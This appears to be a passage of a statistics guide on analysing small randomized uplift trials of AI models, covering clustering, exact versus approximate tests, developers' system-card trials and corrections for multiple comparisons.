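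A trial with few people provides very little information about how much people differ. For example, if eight people each have five normally distributed scores and the true correlation between scores from the same person is 0.3, the usual method will estimate that people do not differ at all in about 8% of trials. The model then treats the 40 scores as independent. If the true correlation is 0.1, this happens in about 30% of trials.

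Software often makes the problem worse by comparing b divided by its standard error with a normal distribution. In this example with a correlation of 0.3, a two-sided test at 0.05 would then give a false positive about 9% of the time. Using a t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom (eight people minus two arms) removes most of the excess over 5%. Standard errors clustered by person have a similar weakness, because they also rely on an estimate of how much people vary that comes from only eight people.

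An analyst can use the model's estimate of b as the statistic in a randomization test that permutes treatment labels across people, keeping each person's observations together. The p-value is then exact even if the model is wrong.

### Raters, discussion and blinding

The design effect also shows how much extra raters help. If two experts' ratings of the same plans have correlation r, the average of k experts' ratings has (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times the variance of a single rating. With r at 0.5, four experts reduce the variance to 63% of a single rating's, eight reduce it to 56%, and adding more can never reduce it below 50%. Going from four experts to eight therefore cuts the variance of an arm's mean by 10%, while doubling the number of plans halves it.

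The rest of the variance comes from real differences between plans, which adding raters cannot remove. Mouton and colleagues think differences in their teams' skills, background and approach probably mattered much more than access to a model. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and all eight adjudicators read that page. Mouton and colleagues suggest using more teams and making them more uniform.

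Some experts are harsher than others. This matters little if every expert rates every plan, because a harsh expert then lowers both arms' scores equally. If each expert rates only some of the plans, the organizers should divide each arm's plans evenly among the experts, so that differences in harshness aren't mistaken for an effect of the model.

The RAND adjudicators met between their two rounds of scoring. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score spoke first, followed by the expert with the highest. A discussion like this can reduce noise if one expert has noticed a fatal flaw that the others missed, but it can also spread one persuasive expert's mistake to the whole panel. The ratings agree more closely afterwards in both cases, so researchers should measure agreement on the scores from before the discussion.

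The RAND scores fell by more than 0.50 points on average after the formal adjudication, over twice the 0.22-point gap between the arms. A fall that affects every plan equally doesn't change a comparison between arms, but it matters when one plan skips adjudication. A late team of experienced model users skipped it and got the highest score of all 15 teams, 5.24, from only four experts. An average reduction would have put that team below 4.74, behind a team that scored 5.11.

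Blinding the experts to who had the model protects the test's validity. Under the null hypothesis, a plan would get the same score in either arm. If the experts know who had the model, their expectations may lead them to mark its users up or down even when the plans are no different, and an exact test will then detect that bias as if it were an effect of the model. If the experts are blind, an eccentric rater cannot raise the false-positive rate, because that rater's scores would be the same under any assignment. Blinding matters more when the experts discuss the plans, since one who recognizes a chatbot's style can tell the rest.

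### Randomizing tasks within people

If the organizers randomize tasks instead of people, each person works both with and without the model, and differences in skill largely cancel out. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) used this design. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks on software they knew well, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

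METR randomized individual tasks, so the trial has 246 units. Suppose the correlation between one developer's tasks had been 0.3. If METR had randomized whole developers, with about 15 tasks each, the design effect would have been 5.3, and the 246 tasks would have given as much information as about 46 independent ones. Comparing tasks within each developer removes the 30% of the variance that they share, so the same tasks would give as much information as about 350 independent ones. These figures assume that AI affects every developer equally.

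Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using each developer's forecast of how long a task would take without AI. The developers made these forecasts before the coin toss, so the assignment could not influence them. The AI tasks happened to be somewhat harder, and without the adjustment the estimated slowdown would have been 34%.

Becker and colleagues do not cluster the tasks by developer in their main interval. They explain that they randomized tasks and did not choose the developers at random, so clustering isn't necessarily appropriate even if one developer's results are correlated. They add that it would be appropriate for anyone willing to treat the developers as a random sample. The number of units therefore depends on the question. There are 246 for estimating whether AI slowed down these 16 people on these tasks, but only 16 for estimating whether it would slow down other developers,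 because the effect may differ from person to person. The choice made little difference in this trial. Clustered standard errors gave similar intervals, and a bootstrap that resampled developers and then their tasks gave somewhat wider ones.

The finding is now out of date, and a weakness in the design hampered METR's attempt to update it. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real speedup is probably larger.

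The design needs developers who will accept either result of the coin toss, and fewer now will. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The coin toss still makes the comparison fair for the tasks they submitted, but those tasks leave out much of the work where AI helps most.

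Dropping tasks after random assignment is worse, because it makes the AI and no-AI tasks different. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would avoid some of these problems, but METR notes that it would reduce statistical power and make it even harder to recruit people who rely on AI.

METR (2026) also published a survey in May, in which respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of such self-reported gains, and the developers in the first trial had misjudged even the direction of the effect.

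A misuse trial can also underestimate uplift if it randomizes which tasks each person does with the model, because people remember what the model taught them. Someone who learns from the model how to free a stuck mainspring can use the same trick on the next clock without the model.

### The *in silico* study of novices

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of design in one study of computer-based work. They randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to one arm each, and most did a single long coding task. An ordinary two-group comparison is enough for these people. Ten people without technical backgrounds answered many shorter questions over two months, alternating between working with and without language models. The numbers of questions and participants imply at least 390 answers from these ten, or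 39 each.

Alternating between conditions makes each person their own comparison, but the order isn't random. Participants could tell which condition came next, and chance could have decided only which condition each person started with. If a coin toss had decided that for each of the ten people, there would be 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible assignments, however many questions they answered.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with language models, about 3.4 times as high. The headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how the statistical model behind it handled repeated answers by the same person, so it is hard to judge whether the interval is wide enough.

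They do explain this for their analysis of how participants worked and wrote. They used mixed models with effects for each participant and question, and sometimes let the effect of AI access vary between participants. If a model failed to fit, they tried other fitting methods, then assumed the same effect of AI access for every participant, and finally used simpler regressions, most with clustered standard errors. Planning for failure was good, but assuming the same effect is risky with so few people. If some of the ten participants gained much more from AI access than others, that assumption makes the interval too narrow.

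The unit is also unclear in the study's most striking claim about safeguards, that 89.6% of participants with model access gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. The supporting table is labeled as covering 57 participants, but its percentages fit only a total of about 77 for the AI condition and about 68 for the other. The 89.6% is therefore probably 69 out of 77, and the table must count some participants more than once.

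A simple check on the headline result would be to count how many of the ten people were more accurate with the models than without them. If a coin toss had set each person's starting condition, the one-sided p-value would be 1/1024 for ten improvements and 11/1024, or about 0.011, for nine.

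## When a large-sample approximation is good enough

In small trials, a test's actual false-positive rate can be far from alpha, its nominal rate. Lydersen (2018), in *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables*, first checks each test's actual rate, then compares power only among the tests whose rate is acceptable. This order makes sense because any test can gain power by allowing more false positives.

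### Five people per arm

A trial with five people per arm has only 36 possible results, so an analyst can list the ones that are significant under each test. The next table lists them for a one-sided alpha of 0.05, with the AI arm's successes first. Power is calculated for a model that raises the success rate from 20% to 80%.

| Test | Significant results | Highest actual false-positive rate | Power |
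|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 5–0, 5–1, 4–0 | 1.1% | 38% |
| Barnard's test | The same, plus 3–0 and 5–2 | 3.1% | 51% |
| Score test, uncorrected | All of these, plus 4–1 | 5.5% | 68% |

Each false-positive rate is the highest that the test can have when all ten people have the same chance of success, whatever that chance is. The score test's rate is highest when the chance is one half, where its six significant results account for 56 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of success and failure.

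Barnard's test and the score test disagree only when the result is 4 successes against 1, as in the original clock trial. That result accounts for 25 of the 56 patterns, so counting it as significant raises the false-positive rate from well below 5% to slightly above.

The score test's false-positive rate exceeds alpha only slightly, and only if the chance of success is between about 39% and 61%. If the chance is 10%, the false-positive rate is 0.5%. Fisher's test keeps the rate at or below alpha, but here it has 30 percentage points less power than the score test. Given these figures, a developer who mainly fears missing uplift could reasonably prefer the score test.

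The score test looks worse if the guarantee has to hold for the people actually recruited. Suppose exactly five of the ten would repair their clocks with or without the model. The score test then gives a false positive in 26 of the 252 possible assignments, or 10.3%.

Doubling the trial to ten people per arm doesn't fix the approximation. The score test's highest rate is 5.8%, slightly worse than before, while the rate for Fisher's test rises to 2.1%.

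### Unequal arms, rare successes and small alphas

Suppose two of ten people have the model, and only one person, who has the model, repairs a clock. The score test gives a z of 2.11 and a one-sided p-value of 0.02. But if the model made no difference, the one capable person had a 2 in 10 chance of being assigned to the AI arm, so the exact p-value is 0.20.

When two people have the model and eight do not, the score test's false positive rate at a nominal 5% level peaks at 9.0%, where the chance of success is about 14%. If eight people have the model and two do not, the rate still peaks at 9.0%, but at a chance of about 86%, and false positives almost never occur at 14%. A small AI arm therefore carries the greater risk of a false positive when few people can do the task without help.

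A stricter alpha also makes the approximation less reliable, because the normal curve may fit well near the middle of the distribution but have a large relative error far out in the tail. Dividing an alpha of 0.05 equally among ten comparisons, for example, gives each one an alpha of 0.005. With five people per arm, a one-sided score test at that level needs a z of 2.576, and 4 against 0 just passes with 2.582. The significant results are 5–0, 5–1 and 4–0, and the actual false-positive rate can reach 1.1%, more than twice the nominal 0.5%.

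### The rule of five

Many researchers choose between exact and approximate tests using a rule of thumb that allows the chi-squared test (the two-sided form of the score test) only if every expected count is at least five. An expected count is the number of successes or failures an arm would have if its success rate equaled the rate for both arms combined. The Handbook of Biological Statistics describes the rule as conventional. In the original clock trial, all four expected counts are 2.5, so the rule requires an exact test.

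Campbell (2007), in *Chi-Squared and Fisher-Irwin Tests of Two-by-Two Tables with Small Sample Recommendations*, traces the rule of five to Fisher and the statistician William Cochran, and reports that Cochran called the number five arbitrary. Campbell computed and compared the false-positive rates of seven two-sided tests, and found that the best policy was to use the "N − 1" chi-squared test if the smallest expected count is at least one, and Fisher's test otherwise. Campbell also found that this policy has more power than the rule of five. The N − 1 test multiplies the usual chi-squared statistic by (N − 1)/N, where N is the total number of people.

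*2 × 2 Tables* (Busing, Weaver and Dubois, 2016) supports the recommendation. It reports that the N − 1 statistic gives more accurate p-values than the usual one and, for a single table, equals the Mantel-Haenszel statistic, which SPSS, SAS, Stata and R often provide.

With five people per arm, Campbell's policy is more lenient than an exact test. For 3 successes against 0, the smallest expected count is 1.5, so the policy allows the N − 1 test, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0495, against 0.17 for Fisher's test. The actual two-sided false-positive rate can reach 6.2% at a nominal 5%. But with arms of two and eight, every expected count is at least one only when there are five successes in total, so the policy requires Fisher's test for the misleading result above, one success against none.

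Meeting the rule of five doesn't guarantee that the tests will agree. In one of Lydersen's examples, with 27 people, every expected count is above six, but the chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.035, Fisher's test 0.057, and the chi-squared test with Yates's correction 0.084. The rule is also the same for every alpha, although the approximation can be much worse at a stricter alpha.

Practical advice remains inconsistent. In the forum answers collected in CTSpedia's *Chi Square versus Fisher's Exact* (2009), one contributor called the rule of five incorrect and another repeated it. LibreTexts' *Fisher's Exact Test* recommends Fisher's test for any sample below 1,000, which is safe but can lose a lot of power. With 25 successes out of 50 in one arm and 15 out of 50 in the other, the one-sided p-value is about 0.034 by Fisher's test and 0.021 by the score test. No single sample-size cutoff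 can separate good approximations from bad ones, because accuracy also depends on the balance of the arms, the success rate and alpha.

### Approximations for ratings

The normal approximation to the rank-sum test works surprisingly well if there are no ties. With five people per arm and a one-sided alpha of 0.05, the result is significant when the AI arm wins at least 21 of the 25 pairs. The exact test has the same cut-off, so both have an actual false-positive rate of 12/252, or 4.8%.

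Far out in the tail, the approximation gives p-values that are too large. If all ten people in the AI arm outscore all ten people in the other arm, the exact one-sided p-value is 1/184,756, or about 0.000005, while the normal curve gives about 0.00008. This overestimate cannot cause a false positive, but it could reduce power if the analyst has chosen a very small alpha.

The approximation is much less reliable when many ratings are tied. Suppose the clockmaker rates seven logs 3 and three logs 6, with all three 6s coming from the AI arm. The normal version gives a one-sided p-value of 0.025, but the exact p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. With only two ratings, the outcome is effectively success or failure, and the normal version of the rank-sum test becomes the N − 1 chi-squared test.

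The t-test also does fairly well with equal arms. For the ratings in the original clock trial, the t-test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.020, against 0.036 for the exact test of means. At an alpha of 0.05, both tests are significant for the same nine of the 252 assignments. At an alpha of 0.025, the t-test is still significant for all nine, so its actual false positive rate for these ten people is 3.6%.

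Unequal arms can cause much larger errors. Suppose three people in an AI arm all get a 6, and seven people in the other arm get 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. Welch's t-test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.033, but it treats the AI arm's average as having no uncertainty because the three ratings are identical. The exact p-value is 0.15, since 18 of the 120 ways to choose three people for the AI arm give an average of at least 6.

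### What "exact" does not guarantee

Computing time is no longer a good reason to approximate at these sizes, because an ordinary laptop can check 36 results, or 252 assignments, almost instantly. Lydersen lists heavy computation as a disadvantage of unconditional tests only for moderate and large samples. Approximations are still useful in trials with hundreds of participants and for complicated models that have no exact equivalent.

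"Exact" describes how the analyst calculates the p-value. The test's guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate holds only if its assumptions are met. The guarantee fails if the analyst treats one person's repeated tasks as independent, and it may not cover a claim about the average effect if the test's null hypothesis is that the treatment affects no one.

An exact test does not correct for a bad design. If the organizers let keen AI users choose the AI arm, a small p-value may arise only because keen people write better plans. An approximate test on well-randomized, blindly scored data is more trustworthy than an exact test on data from such a trial.

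### Error bars for small benchmarks

A similar debate has begun over automated tests of AI models. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against error bars based on the central limit theorem (CLT) when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. The CLT is the reason averages of large samples approximately follow a normal curve. They study models rather than human participants, so their sample size is the number of questions.

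Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each type of confidence interval contained the model's true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the normal approximation (Wald intervals) contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wald intervals shrink to a single point if a model gets every question right or every question wrong. Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the observed answers, also did badly.

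Bowyer and colleagues recommend two intervals for a single accuracy: the Wilson score interval, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally plausible. They recommend Bayesian intervals for comparing two models. Intervals based on Fisher's test contain the true value at least as often as stated but are wider than necessary. When several questions concerned the same passage of text, even an exact interval for a single accuracy failed, because it assumes independent answers. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size.

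Their Bayesian comparison is easy to apply to an uplift trial. For 4 successes against 1 in the clock trial, it gives a 96% probability that the AI arm has the higher true success rate. But an analyst who declares uplift whenever this probability is at least 95% will do so for the same six results as with the uncorrected score test, so the actual false-positive rate can also reach 5.5%.

The basic simulations also give the Bayesian intervals an advantage, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that these intervals assume. The intervals' coverage is therefore correct on average by construction. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal-theory ones. But correct coverage on average is a weaker guarantee than an exact test's, which holds whatever the true success rate is.

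Bowyer and colleagues decline to give a sample size above which the normal approximation is always safe. They argue that the answer depends too much on context, and that better methods are just as easy to use and no worse for large samples. The same reasoning applies to uplift trials.

### What developers report

Few developers publish uplift trials with human participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and found one such trial, from Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people per group. Developers usually describe these trials in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety tests.

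Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger trial, in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | Not stated in the text |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
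| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic writes that people with Mythos Preview produced "significantly better protocols" than the internet-only group. The text gives no test, p-value or interval, so readers cannot tell whether "significantly" means statistically significant. It also doesn't say that Anthropic assigned people to the groups at random.

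If the assignment was random, an exact test would be easy. There are 18,564 ways to divide 18 people into groups of 12 and 6, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.00005. An exact test would also be safer because one group is twice the size of the other. Publishing the 18 scores would let anyone run it.

The card also includes an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5, with ten people using the model and 11 in a separate control group. If those 11 were added to the six in the newer control group, no test could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the schedule, because the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic also warns that trial conditions may explain some of the differences.

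Anthropic's main threshold was a fixed number rather than a comparison between groups. It would have considered the result notable if people using Mythos Preview averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The best protocol written with the model had two, so all 12 participants were above the threshold. An interval would still be useful, but sampling error is unlikely to have changed this conclusion. In a second exercise, ten people used the model to write plans. The card describes no control group for this exercise, so its results cannot measure uplift over the internet alone.

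A comparison between small groups can still influence a decision. Anthropic considers whether Claude Mythos 5 crosses its threshold for help with novel weapons in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The strongest evidence that it does includes an exercise in which two-person teams of general biologists "outperformed" teams of specialists overall. The card's conclusions give no p-value or interval for this difference. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross the threshold, partly because of weaknesses that experts had described.

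Outside reviewers have also expressed concern about the small numbers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.1, a later model, probably does not cross the same threshold. But it objects that the decision relies heavily on subjective evaluations that may involve fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. It proposes recruiting more experts, which would help far more than a better statistical test.

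OpenAI's recent cards rely more on testing the model itself. All the biological and chemical evaluations listed in the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (OpenAI, 2026) do this, as do the three evaluations of GPT-6.2 that *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights. One of those three, Bio-Probe, tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, a sample small enough for Bowyer and colleagues' warning to apply. Results from the same academic also may not be independent.

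## Methods of correcting for multiple comparisons

Suppose a trial measures 20 independent outcomes and the model affects none of them. If the analyst tests each outcome at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit, and testing ten independent outcomes at that level raises the chance of at least one such error to about 22%.

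The chance of at least one false positive is lower when outcomes are correlated. If every pair of the 20 test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, that chance falls from 64% to about 34% in one-sided tests. Conservative tests also lower it. Fisher's exact test with five people per arm has an actual false-positive rate of at most 1.1%, so 20 independent outcomes would give at least one false positive in at most 19% of trials.

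### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, counting the share as zero when nothing is significant. If the model affects no outcome, the two rates are equal, because every significant result is then a false positive. Otherwise the false discovery rate is usually lower, so a method that controls only this rate can declare more results significant.

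Suppose a trial measures 20 independent outcomes, and a model clearly helps with ten and has no effect on the other ten. The usual method for holding the false discovery rate at 5% will then test the other ten at a threshold of about 0.0275. On average, only 2.5% of the significant results will be false, but the chance of at least one false positive is about 24%. The method may be fine for choosing measures for a larger trial, but it gives weak protection against a false positive in any single claim.

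### Four methods on the same five p-values

Suppose a trial has five outcomes with p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30. The table gives the threshold each method sets for each p-value at an overall alpha of 0.05.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm and Hochberg | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
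| 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bonferroni's method divides alpha by the number of tests. With five tests and an alpha of 0.05, the threshold for each test is 0.01, and only 0.004 passes. The family-wise error rate is then at most 0.05, however the outcomes are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The shares of alpha need not be equal, but the organizers must fix them in advance. The FDA gives the example of splitting alpha among four outcomes in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

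Holm's method compares each p-value, from smallest to largest, with alpha divided by the number of outcomes not yet tested. Here 0.004 passes at 0.05/5 and 0.011 passes at 0.05/4, but 0.020 fails at 0.05/3. Testing stops there, and the remaining p-values are not significant. Holm's thresholds are never below Bonferroni's, so the method never produces fewer significant results.

Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence. Suppose three of the five outcomes have no real effect. When the method tests the first of these three, it has already tested at most two others, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. A false positive therefore requires at least one of these three outcomes to have a p-value of 0.05/3 or less, which by Bonferroni's argument has a probability of at most 5%.

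Hochberg's method uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts with the largest p-value and works down until one meets its threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant. The two methods agree for these five outcomes, but they can differ. With two p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, both results are significant under Hochberg's method because 0.04 is below 0.05, while neither is significant under Holm's because 0.03 is above 0.025.

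Hochberg's method has more power than Holm's, but it is guaranteed to control the family-wise error rate only for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. The FDA reports that in simulations Hochberg's method usually controlled the error rate for positively correlated outcomes but failed to for some negatively correlated ones. Holm's method is safer for outcomes that could be negatively correlated, such as speed and quality in an uplift trial, where people who rush may do worse work.

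The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets the threshold for each at alpha times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value that meets its threshold, here 0.035, and all smaller p-values count as significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli version works under any dependence among the tests, as Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) note in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or 2.28. Only the p-value of 0.004 then passes, so in this example the version rejects no more hypotheses than Bonferroni's method, despite its weaker guarantee.

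Software often reports adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare directly with the overall alpha. Holm's method multiplies the five p-values, ordered from smallest to largest, by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and raises any result lower than the one before it to equal that one. This gives 0.020, 0.044, 0.060, 0.070 and 0.30.

### Reshuffling whole participants

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods allow for the worst possible dependence between outcomes. Westfall and Young's 1993 method uses the dependence in the trial's own data.

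1. Test each outcome separately and record its p-value.
2. Reshuffle the arm labels among the participants, keeping all of each person's outcomes together.
3. Recompute every test on the reshuffled data and keep only the smallest p-value.
4. Repeat this for every possible assignment, or for a large random sample. An outcome's adjusted p-value is the share of assignments whose smallest p-value is no larger than that outcome's own.

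In the original clock trial, the exact one-sided p-value was 26/252 for the number of running clocks and 9/252 for the average ratings. Bonferroni's method doubles the smaller p-value to 0.071. When the data are reshuffled, nine assignments give a p-value of 9/252 or less for the ratings. Only one assignment does so for the number of running clocks, the one that puts all five successful repairers in the AI arm. At most ten assignments therefore give a p-value that small on at least one outcome, so the adjusted p-value for the ratings is at most 10/252, or 0.040.

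An analyst who tries two analyses and reports the better one can use the minP adjustment to control the false-positive rate. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) recommends it for researchers who analyse one question in several ways, because the resulting tests are often strongly dependent.

The correction in the clock trial is smaller because there are gaps between the possible p-values of Fisher's test. Correlation between outcomes can reduce the correction more. If the people who score well on one outcome also score well on another, the same reshuffled assignments produce small p-values on both, so fewer assignments count against the result. Two identical outcomes need no correction. For five one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01. The threshold that gives a family-wise error rate of exactly 5% is about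 0.013 if every pair of statistics has a correlation of 0.5, and about 0.025 if the correlation is 0.9.

In simulations by Meinshausen and colleagues, Westfall and Young's method had 20% to 250% more power than Holm's. But they simulated at least 100 outcomes with 50 observations per group, and the largest gains came with many hypotheses and high correlations. An uplift trial with five moderately correlated outcomes will gain much less.

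The method is exact if the model affects nobody on any outcome. If the model affects some outcomes, the method also needs subset pivotality, as Meinshausen and colleagues call it, to control the family-wise error rate. This condition requires the p-values of the unaffected outcomes to have the same joint distribution whether or not the model affects the other outcomes. A randomized trial meets it if each p-value depends only on the arm labels and the outcome being tested.

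The FDA warns that resampling methods usually need large samples, and that false positives may increase if the two groups' data have differently shaped distributions. As with a single randomization test, unequal shapes are a concern only for claims about average effects.

### When no result can pass

With six people per arm, there are 924 ways to assign participants, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/924, or 0.00108. Bonferroni's threshold for 50 outcomes is 0.001, so no outcome could pass, even if everyone in the AI arm outscored everyone in the other arm on all 50.

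If all assignments are equally likely, the largest number of one-sided tests that can use Bonferroni's method and still reach significance is alpha times the number of possible assignments, rounded down. At an overall alpha of 0.05, this is 3 tests with four people per arm, 12 with five and 46 with six. RAND's red-team study had 81 possible assignments, so its limit would have been four tests.

For two-sided rank-sum tests without ties, Meinshausen and colleagues show that a total sample size of 2 log₂(m/alpha) + 2 is always enough to make significance possible with m outcomes and equal arms. For 20 outcomes at 0.05, the formula gives 20 people. However, 12 are enough, because they can be assigned to equal arms in 924 ways, and the smallest possible p-value, 2/924, is already below 0.05/20.

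Holm's method cannot make any of the 50 outcomes significant, because its first step uses Bonferroni's threshold. Hochberg's method would require five outcomes with a p-value of 1/924, and Benjamini-Hochberg would require two. Under Westfall and Young's method, a single such outcome could be significant if the outcomes are closely related. If the same six people score highest on all 50, only one assignment of people to groups produces a p-value of 1/924 on any outcome, so the adjusted p-value is also 1/924.

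### Tarone's method and its successors

Success-or-failure outcomes pose another difficulty, because the smallest possible Fisher p-value depends on how many people succeed in total. Suppose 12 people, six per arm, attempt a clock repair with ten milestones, and fewer people reach each successive milestone.

| People who reached the milestone | Number of milestones | Smallest possible one-sided p-value |
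|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 or 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 or 2 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.091 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.030 |
| 7 or 5 | 2 | 0.0076 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.0011 |

Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005, so only the milestone that six people reached could be significant. Tarone pointed out in 1990 that a test that cannot reach the threshold cannot produce a false positive, so the correction need not count it. Zhu and Guo (2017) describe the procedure in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*. The analyst tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each time counting the tests whose smallest possible p-value is at most alpha/k. The threshold is alpha/k for the first k at which this count is at most k.

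Tarone's method divides 0.05 by the smallest k for which no more than k tests could reach 0.05/k. Here four tests could reach 0.05, three could reach 0.025, and the same three could reach 0.0167, so k is 3 and the threshold is 0.0167, over three times Bonferroni's. If seven people reached a milestone, six of them in the AI arm, the p-value is 0.0076, which is significant by Tarone's method but not by Bonferroni's. Choosing the tests this way is legitimate because it uses only the totals, which Fisher's test already treats as fixed.

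*Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) describes a simpler version, which drops every test that could not pass Bonferroni's original threshold and corrects only for the rest. In this example, it would keep one milestone and test it at the full 0.05 level. A result of 5 against 1 on that milestone would then be significant (p = 0.040), but no result on any other milestone could be.

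Under Tarone's method, raising alpha can make the threshold stricter, because it can allow another test to reach significance. For the ten milestones, raising alpha from 0.015 to 0.016 lowers the threshold from 0.0075 to 0.0053. Zhu and Guo credit Hommel and Krummenauer, and separately Roth, with versions that avoid this flaw.

Zhu and Guo also propose a more powerful method that uses all the possible p-values of each test, not just the smallest. To adjust an observed p-value, the analyst adds up each test's probability of producing a p-value that small or smaller if there were no effect. Suppose all six people in the AI arm and two in the other arm reach a milestone, which gives a p-value of 0.030. The probabilities are 0.030 for this milestone, 0.0076 each for the milestone that seven people reached and the one that five reached, 0.0011 for the one that six reached, and zero for the other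 six milestones. The adjusted p-value is 0.047. Bonferroni's method would give 0.30, and the result would not be significant under Tarone's method either.

Both methods control the family-wise error rate, whatever the dependence between the tests. They give the same answer as Bonferroni's method if every test has the same possible p-values, as rank-sum tests do when there are no ties.

Ristl, Xi and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints*, also use the correlation between outcomes. They reshuffle whole participants and let a computer choose which combinations of results count as significant, keeping the total probability of those combinations within alpha. To make claims about individual outcomes, they use closed testing, in which an outcome is significant only if every set of outcomes that includes it also passes a joint test. (Holm's method is closed testing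 with Bonferroni's method as the joint test.)

One illustration of a joint test uses invented data based on a trial in premature babies, with 94 in one group and 81 in the other. The one-sided Fisher p-values for the two outcomes are 0.0005 and 0.34. Three versions of the joint test give a p-value of about 0.0002, so the smaller individual p-value stays at 0.0005 after adjustment, whereas Bonferroni's method would double it. The joint tests need special software and assume that any outcomes without an effect have the same joint distribution in both groups.

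### Designs that need no correction

A single primary outcome needs no correction. The organizers can still report the other outcomes with intervals, but they cannot make one of them the primary outcome if the result for the original one is disappointing.

If several outcomes matter, the organizers can fix an order before seeing the data and test each outcome at the full alpha until one is not significant. The probability of any false positive is at most alpha, because one can occur only if the first outcome in the order that has no real effect passes its test. With the five p-values above, this method would give four significant results if the outcome with a p-value of 0.30 came last, but none if it came first. A trial of several models has a natural order, from the model that the organizers expect to be strongest to the one they expect to be weakest.

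Another option is to combine the outcomes into one score, as RAND did with biological and operational feasibility. O'Brien's rank-sum test does this without assuming that different scales are comparable. The analyst ranks all participants on each outcome, adds up each person's ranks, and compares the totals between the arms. In this example, a clockmaker judges eight people on three parts of a repair, and 8 is the best rank.

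| Participant | Diagnosis | Repair | Reassembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm, 1 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| AI arm, 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| AI arm, 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| AI arm, 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| Internet only, 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Internet only, 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Internet only, 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Internet only, 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

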